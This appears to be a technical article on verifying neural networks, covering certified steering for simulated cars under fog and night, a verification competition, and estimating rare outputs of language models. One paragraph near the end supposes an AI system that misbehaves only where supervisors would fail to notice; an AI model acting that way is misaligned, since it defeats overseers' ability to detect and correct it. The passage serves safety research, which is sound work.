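A camera network has thousands of inputs, too many for engineers to divide its input space into boxes and prove an error limit in each one, as avionics engineers can for a function of a few sensor readings. A verifier can still help if the images it must cover depend on only a few numbers. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) applies this approach to networks that steer a simulated car, using a single number, the strength of a disturbance such as fog.

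### A line between two images

They used a highway loop and an urban arterial in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. For each road they trained two small networks that turn a camera image into a steering command. They trained one only on images from clear conditions and the other, the mixed-trained network, on images from clear conditions, fog, night and low sun, which puts much of the road in shadow. The smallest network has 5,152 ReLU neurons and the largest has 101,888. The car travels at a constant 20 miles per hour.

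At a series of positions along the road, called poses, the simulator renders the same view twice, once in clear conditions and once in the disturbed condition. The disturbance family is every blend of the two images. At pose $j$,

$$x_j(s)=x_j^{\text{clear}}+s\,\big(x_j^{\text{cond}}-x_j^{\text{clear}}\big),\qquad 0\le s\le 1$$

where $s$ is the strength. A pixel ball wide enough to include a night image would also include images that no camera could take. The blend has one free number, so the verifier has far less to cover.

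Ghalan and colleagues used the verifier CROWN, whose linear relaxations are tighter over shorter ranges. At each pose, they therefore split the range of strengths into 16 pieces and calculated bounds on the steering command for each. With only four pieces, one bound was 7% above the permitted limit.

### From a steering error to leaving the lane

The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so a centred car has 0.668 metres to spare on each side. A small constant steering error $e$ turns a car with speed $v$ and wheelbase $L$ away from its lane at a rate of $ve/L$. After $t$ seconds its heading is off by $vet/L$, and it is moving sideways at about $v^2et/L$. Adding this up over $T$ seconds gives a sideways offset of

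$$y=\frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,e$$

With $T=1.85$ seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the 0.668 metres. Ghalan and colleagues compare the network's steering at each pose with its steering on the clear image, and average the change over the whole road. They certify the network if this average cannot exceed 0.84 degrees in either direction, even when the strength differs from pose to pose.

The arterial has 133 poses. With ten strengths at each, running the network 1,330 times finds the worst average exactly. Each term in the average depends only on the strength at one pose, so the worst average is the average of the worst values. This avoids testing all $10^{133}$ combinations, which they point out are too many to drive or sample. The proof also covers the strengths between those ten, using 2,128 short calculations.

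### Ten agreements in twelve

Each test case is one network driving three laps on one road in one condition. Four of the 16 are vacuous because the disturbance in clear conditions is zero by definition. These are the other 12.

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained | Passed, certified | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused |
| Highway, mixed-trained | Passed, certified | Passed, certified | Passed, certified |
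| Arterial, clear-trained | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused | Left lane, refused |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | Passed, refused | Passed, refused | Passed, certified |

The verification result matches the driving result in 10 of the 12 cases, but the simpler rule that a network can drive only in the conditions it was trained on is right in 11. Networks trained on mixed conditions were also certain to pass their six driving tests, because the researchers verified a network only after it had driven successfully in all its training conditions. They chose the criterion and its constant using the highway cases, so only the arterial cases are an independent check, and verification matches driving in four of those six.

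The two disagreements occur with the mixed-trained network in fog and at night on the arterial. A lap uses one strength for the whole road, and no single strength takes the average past the limit. When the strength was allowed to vary from pose to pose, Ghalan and colleagues found combinations that reach 1.18 and 1.21 times the limit. These combinations actually violate the criterion, so a better verifier could not have certified either case.

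It is less clear whether weather could produce these combinations of fog strengths. Each pose gets the strength that pushes the steering furthest in one direction, so the strength can change sharply between neighbouring poses, which are only about 14 metres apart. Real fog varies gradually along a road. Limiting how much the strength can change between neighbouring poses would exclude the impossible combinations.

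### Whether a strength of 0.41 made the car leave its lane

With the clear-trained network steering, the car left its lane on every lap of the arterial in fog and in low sun. At full strength, the average steering change was 0.69 of the limit in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so a check at full strength alone would have certified the network in both conditions. The steering change was largest at a strength of 0.41 for fog, where it reached 1.01 times the limit, and 0.60 for low sun, where it reached 1.87 times. Ghalan and colleagues write that these intermediate strengths explain the failures.

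They can't, because the car drove those laps at full strength. The criterion predicts that the car stays in its lane at that strength, but the car left it. The same seems to have happened in low sun on the highway, where no single strength took the clear-trained network past the limit. So the criterion, when applied to the conditions on the road that day, misses at least three of the five cases in which the car left its lane. The verifier rejected those cases because of strengths, or mixtures of strengths, that the car never encountered.

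A more likely explanation is that averaging over the whole road hides local errors. The poses are 1.6 seconds apart. Suppose the steering is off by five times the limit at two neighbouring poses and unaffected at the other 131. The average error is then under 8% of the limit, but a steering error of five times the limit, held for 1.85 seconds, moves the car 3.3 metres sideways. Errors to the left on one bend and to the right on another also cancel in the average. Once the car has drifted, its camera records the road from positions that are not among the poses.

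Ghalan and colleagues first tried using the worst single frame instead of the average, but this was too strict and rejected networks that drive well. The average is too lenient. A sound criterion would probably have to track how the car's position changes in response to its own steering, which is a much harder verification problem. In future work, they plan to drive the arterial at intermediate strengths, which would at least test whether the predicted failures are real.

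### How much depends on the limit

The researchers fitted $T$, 1.85 seconds, to the steering errors at which cars began to leave the highway lane. They report that every highway verdict holds over a 1.7-fold range of values, which includes the roughly 1.5 seconds that human drivers take to react to a surprise. The arterial verdicts are more sensitive to $T$. The limit is inversely proportional to $T^2$, so at 1.5 seconds it would be 52% higher, and the two combinations that justify the refusals in fog and at night would fall below the limit, to 0.78 and 0.80 of its value.

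The limit also assumes that the car starts in the middle of its lane. In clear conditions on the arterial, the mixed-trained network already strays up to 1.30 feet from the middle, out of an allowed 2.19 feet (the same 0.668 metres). That leaves 0.89 feet for the disturbance, but the criterion allows the disturbance all 2.19. The car strayed the full 2.19 feet in low sun, where this network has a certificate, and 1.00 foot at night, where the verifier did not certify it.

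### Blended images and real fog

Both ends of each blend are simulator images, but the images in between may not look like any real weather. In the standard physical model of fog, the share of light that gets through falls exponentially with distance. If dense fog lets through 90% of the light from a nearby lane marking and 10% from a distant one, fog half as dense lets through 95% and 32%. A blend would need a strength of about 0.51 to match the near marking and 0.76 to match the far one, so no single strength reproduces the lighter fog.

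Similarly, an equal blend of a daytime image and a nighttime image looks like a double exposure with the headlights at half brightness. During a real sunset, shadows move along the road instead of fading in.

These differences might affect the steering, and a result from Ghalan and colleagues shows why this is worth checking. They first tried the physical fog model, which reproduced CARLA's fog images fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.848. They dropped it because the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the rendered fog. The blends should be tested the same way, which is easy because CARLA can render fog at intermediate densities.

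### From certified strengths to an error rate

A line of blended images has practically no probability mass among all the images a camera might take. To use such a certificate in the hybrid method, a team would have to define the verified region by driving conditions instead of pixels, for example "every drive on this road in fog of any strength". The rate at which the car leaves its lane, per drive, is then

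$$R=\sum_{c}P(c)\int_0^1 r_c(s)\,f_c(s)\,ds$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of drives in condition $c$, $f_c$ is the distribution of strengths in that condition, and $r_c(s)$ is the chance of leaving the lane at strength $s$. If the strength changes during a drive, $f_c$ has to become a distribution over whole profiles of strength along the road. The chance $r_c(s)$ must also average over the car's position in the lane, other traffic and anything else that changes the image.

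A sound certificate for every strength of a condition would make $r_c$ zero throughout that condition, so $f_c$ would not be needed. Weather records would supply $P(c)$. Suppose certified fog, night and low sun made up 40% of drives. If 1,000 random drives in the remaining conditions produced no failures, the overall rate would be at most 0.18% at 95% confidence, compared with 0.30% from 1,000 failure-free drives sampled from all conditions. Clear weather is among the remaining conditions because the certificates only compare other conditions with it.

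When a certificate covers only some strengths, the share of drives it leaves uncovered depends heavily on $f_c$. If the network were certified except between strengths of 0.4 and 0.8, an even spread of strengths would put 40% of drives in the gap. If 90% of drives had a strength above 0.8, at most 10% would fall there.

The published certificates can't support this calculation yet, because the car left its lane in some cases where the criterion was satisfied at the strength used in the drive. The laps also add little statistical evidence. Three laps without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 63%, at 95% confidence, if the laps are independent. That assumption is doubtful because the researchers deliberately made the simulator repeatable.

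### What verifiers can handle

The steering networks are small because the researchers needed to verify them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results on what verifiers can do. Thirteen tools attempted 30 sets of problems, compared with eight teams and 25 sets in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows its results on seven sets.

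| Problem set | Weights | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Generated road scenes | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
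| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, by far the largest network in the table, but some of those properties allow only one pixel to change. The moving-camera proofs cover tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

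The generated road scenes are another disturbance family. One network generates a picture from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that describe the surroundings. A second network estimates that distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate matches the original distance. Five numbers allow more variety than one, but the proof covers only pictures that the first network can generate.

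The competition also includes image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. The best of these on CIFAR-10 has a certified accuracy of 66%, which means that for 66% of test images, it gives the correct label and provably keeps it when each pixel changes by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. The images within that range form a small ball around the test image. Certified accuracy isn't the mass $p$, because new images almost never fall inside these balls. A verifier could check a ball around each new image, but without a label nobody would know whether the certified answer was right.

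Even with those classifiers, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of 60,000 properties within 1,000 seconds each, and 14% for one network.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are even harder to verify. The two transformers in the competition have two or three layers, about 60% accuracy and a simplified normalisation step. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of their 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it came tenth overall and gave ten incorrect results on other problems. Its proofs may be right, but the organisers of this set had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so the competition had little chance of exposing a false proof. A language model with 8 billion weights is about 100,000 times the size of these transformers.

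### Regions of text and correct answers

A faster verifier would still need a property to prove. For an image, a team can at least specify that every pixel stays within 2/255 of its original value. No such numerical range defines sentences with the same meaning, because changing one word can reverse what a sentence means, and a paraphrase can keep the meaning without sharing any words. Listing these sentences is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ prompts of 100 tokens.

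The sentence classifiers in the competition get around this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. The designers took sentences from two datasets, one of users asking whether they are talking to a robot and one of medical questions. They made variants of each sentence by adding typos, changing words and having a language model paraphrase it. An existing model turned each variant into 30 numbers, and the smallest box containing the variants became the region to verify. The verifier had to prove that a small classifier gives the right class throughout the box.

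This is the language example most similar to those in the earlier sections. A team could estimate $p$ by counting the real messages whose embeddings fall in the proved boxes, and test the classifier on the rest. Label constancy is again the weak point, because messages with different meanings may fall in the same box. A counterexample is also hard to interpret, because it is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. The proof covers only the small classifier, which has 128 hidden neurons.

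The correct output is just as hard to specify when a language model writes free-form text. Many answers to a medical question are acceptable, and no formula separates them from the harmful ones. Formal properties exist for narrower tasks, such as choosing one of two labels or never producing a particular word.

### Certificates for random changes to a prompt

Some researchers settle for a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) studies the effects of prompt changes that a human reader would ignore, such as typos, invisible characters or a different layout. It represents the change as random noise added to the $n$ numbers that enter some part of the model, and limits how far that part's output can move.

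In the simplest version, the noise in each coordinate is independent and lies between $-c$ and $c$. The output has a Lipschitz constant $\gamma$, meaning that it changes by at most $\gamma$ per unit of distance moved by the input. For $m$ given prompts, the output then moves by less than

$$\varepsilon=B+c\gamma\sqrt{2n\ln\frac{2m}{\phi}}$$

on all of them with probability at least $1-\phi$. The first term, $B$, limits the average shift that the noise causes. The second limits the variation around that average, and it follows from McDiarmid's inequality, with $\phi$ shared equally among the prompts.

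If distance is Euclidean, as the notation suggests, this certificate gives no information beyond the Lipschitz constant $\gamma$. Noise of at most $c$ in each coordinate moves the input by at most $c\sqrt n$, so the output never moves by more than $c\gamma\sqrt n$. For 4,096 coordinates, 100 prompts and $\phi=0.05$, this guaranteed limit is $64c\gamma$, while the certificate's probabilistic limit is $B+261c\gamma$.

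A second version needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor independent noise:

$$\varepsilon=B+\sqrt{\frac{Vm}{\phi}}$$

where $V$ limits the variance of the change. This is Chebyshev's inequality, and it is more useful, but only for moderate confidence. For one prompt and $\phi=0.05$ the second term is 4.5 standard deviations. For a one-in-a-million failure probability it is 1,000. Somebody also has to estimate $B$ and $V$, normally by running the model on sampled changes.

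If the chosen answer's score leads the others by more than the scores can change, the answer probably stays the same, though it may still be wrong, as with local robustness. In the hybrid method, $\phi$ would count as an extra share of errors inside the region, but only if real users changed their prompts in the same way as the researchers' noise does.

Zhou and colleagues use the analysis mainly to improve the models. They subtract the average shift from the output, which in some tasks recovers part of the accuracy lost to the noise. Their experiments cover classification tasks on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. For claims about prompts in general, they hold back 30 of the 200 examples per task (15%). That is too few for a strong claim, because even if none of the 30 failed, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%.

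### Estimating rare outputs without a proof

A service that answers 100 million prompts a day will meet a one-in-a-billion failure about every ten days. Wu and Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), define the problem of low-probability estimation as finding

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big]$$

efficiently, where $M$ is the model, $D$ is a specified distribution of prompts and $C$ is a formal test of the output. With $n$ random prompts and a probability well below $1/n$, the test almost never comes out positive, so sampling can't tell $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$. Their experiments use a simple property: whether a particular token is the model's top choice for the next one.

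One approach is importance sampling, which uses a search to make prompts that trigger the output more common in the sample, then gives each of them less weight in the estimate. If the search makes a prompt 10,000 times as common, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth. The estimate is unbiased in principle, but for the rarest outputs the search often finds no triggering prompt, and the estimate is zero.

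A second approach, quadratic logit decomposition, uses activations, the numbers inside the network just before it picks a token. It splits each recorded activation into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. Ten thousand activations give 100 million combinations, enough to see much rarer events. The method treats the two parts as independent. Suppose the network picks the target only when each part has a certain property, and each property occurs once in 1,000 prompts. The method would estimate the probability as one in a million, but the true probability is one in 1,000 if the properties always occur together and zero if they never do.

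Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, instead reach the rare event in stages. Their method starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, copies them, moves the copies at random and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each stage, so seven stages that each keep a tenth give one in ten million. The random moves follow a distribution fitted to the activations, and any error in the fit carries over to the estimate.

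They tested it on transformers with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, it beat the decomposition method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the decomposition method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. That tendency does not guarantee an upper bound, and neither method provides a confidence level for the true rate. Parulekar and Liu also criticise Wu and Hilton's evaluation for adjusting the estimates using the true probabilities, which are unknown in deployment.

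*Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a further reason to want such estimates. An AI system trying to evade supervision might misbehave only in the rare cases where its supervisors would fail to notice, and ordinary benchmarks are too small to include those cases. But if $D$ leaves out the situations in which the system would misbehave, even a perfect estimator will return a reassuringly low error rate. The estimate also requires a formal test for misbehavior, and a test on a single token falls far short of that.

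### What carries over

The exact test-set bound also holds for a model of any size under the same assumptions, as long as someone can mark each output right or wrong.

The identity $R=(1-p)R_{\text{out}}$ also holds for any model. However, camera networks and language models lack a verified region with a large mass and no errors, and none of the proofs above provides one. Low-probability estimation could give a rough value for $R_{\text{out}}$ when the outside tests find no failures, but it can't replace the bound.

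For some language-model tasks, a team can get such a region by checking the outputs instead of the network. Suppose a model writes short programs from formal specifications, and a sound program verifier proves 90% of them correct. The region is the set of requests whose programs are proved correct. The team can count those requests to estimate $p$ and have reviewers check only programs from the other 10%, some of which may be correct but too hard for the verifier. If reviewers check a random 1,000 of these and find no errors, the overall error rate is at most 0.030% at 95% confidence, treating the 90% as exact. This method works for a model of any size, but only if somebody can write the specification. Nobody can write one for a medical answer, so the team has to rely on ordinary tests there.
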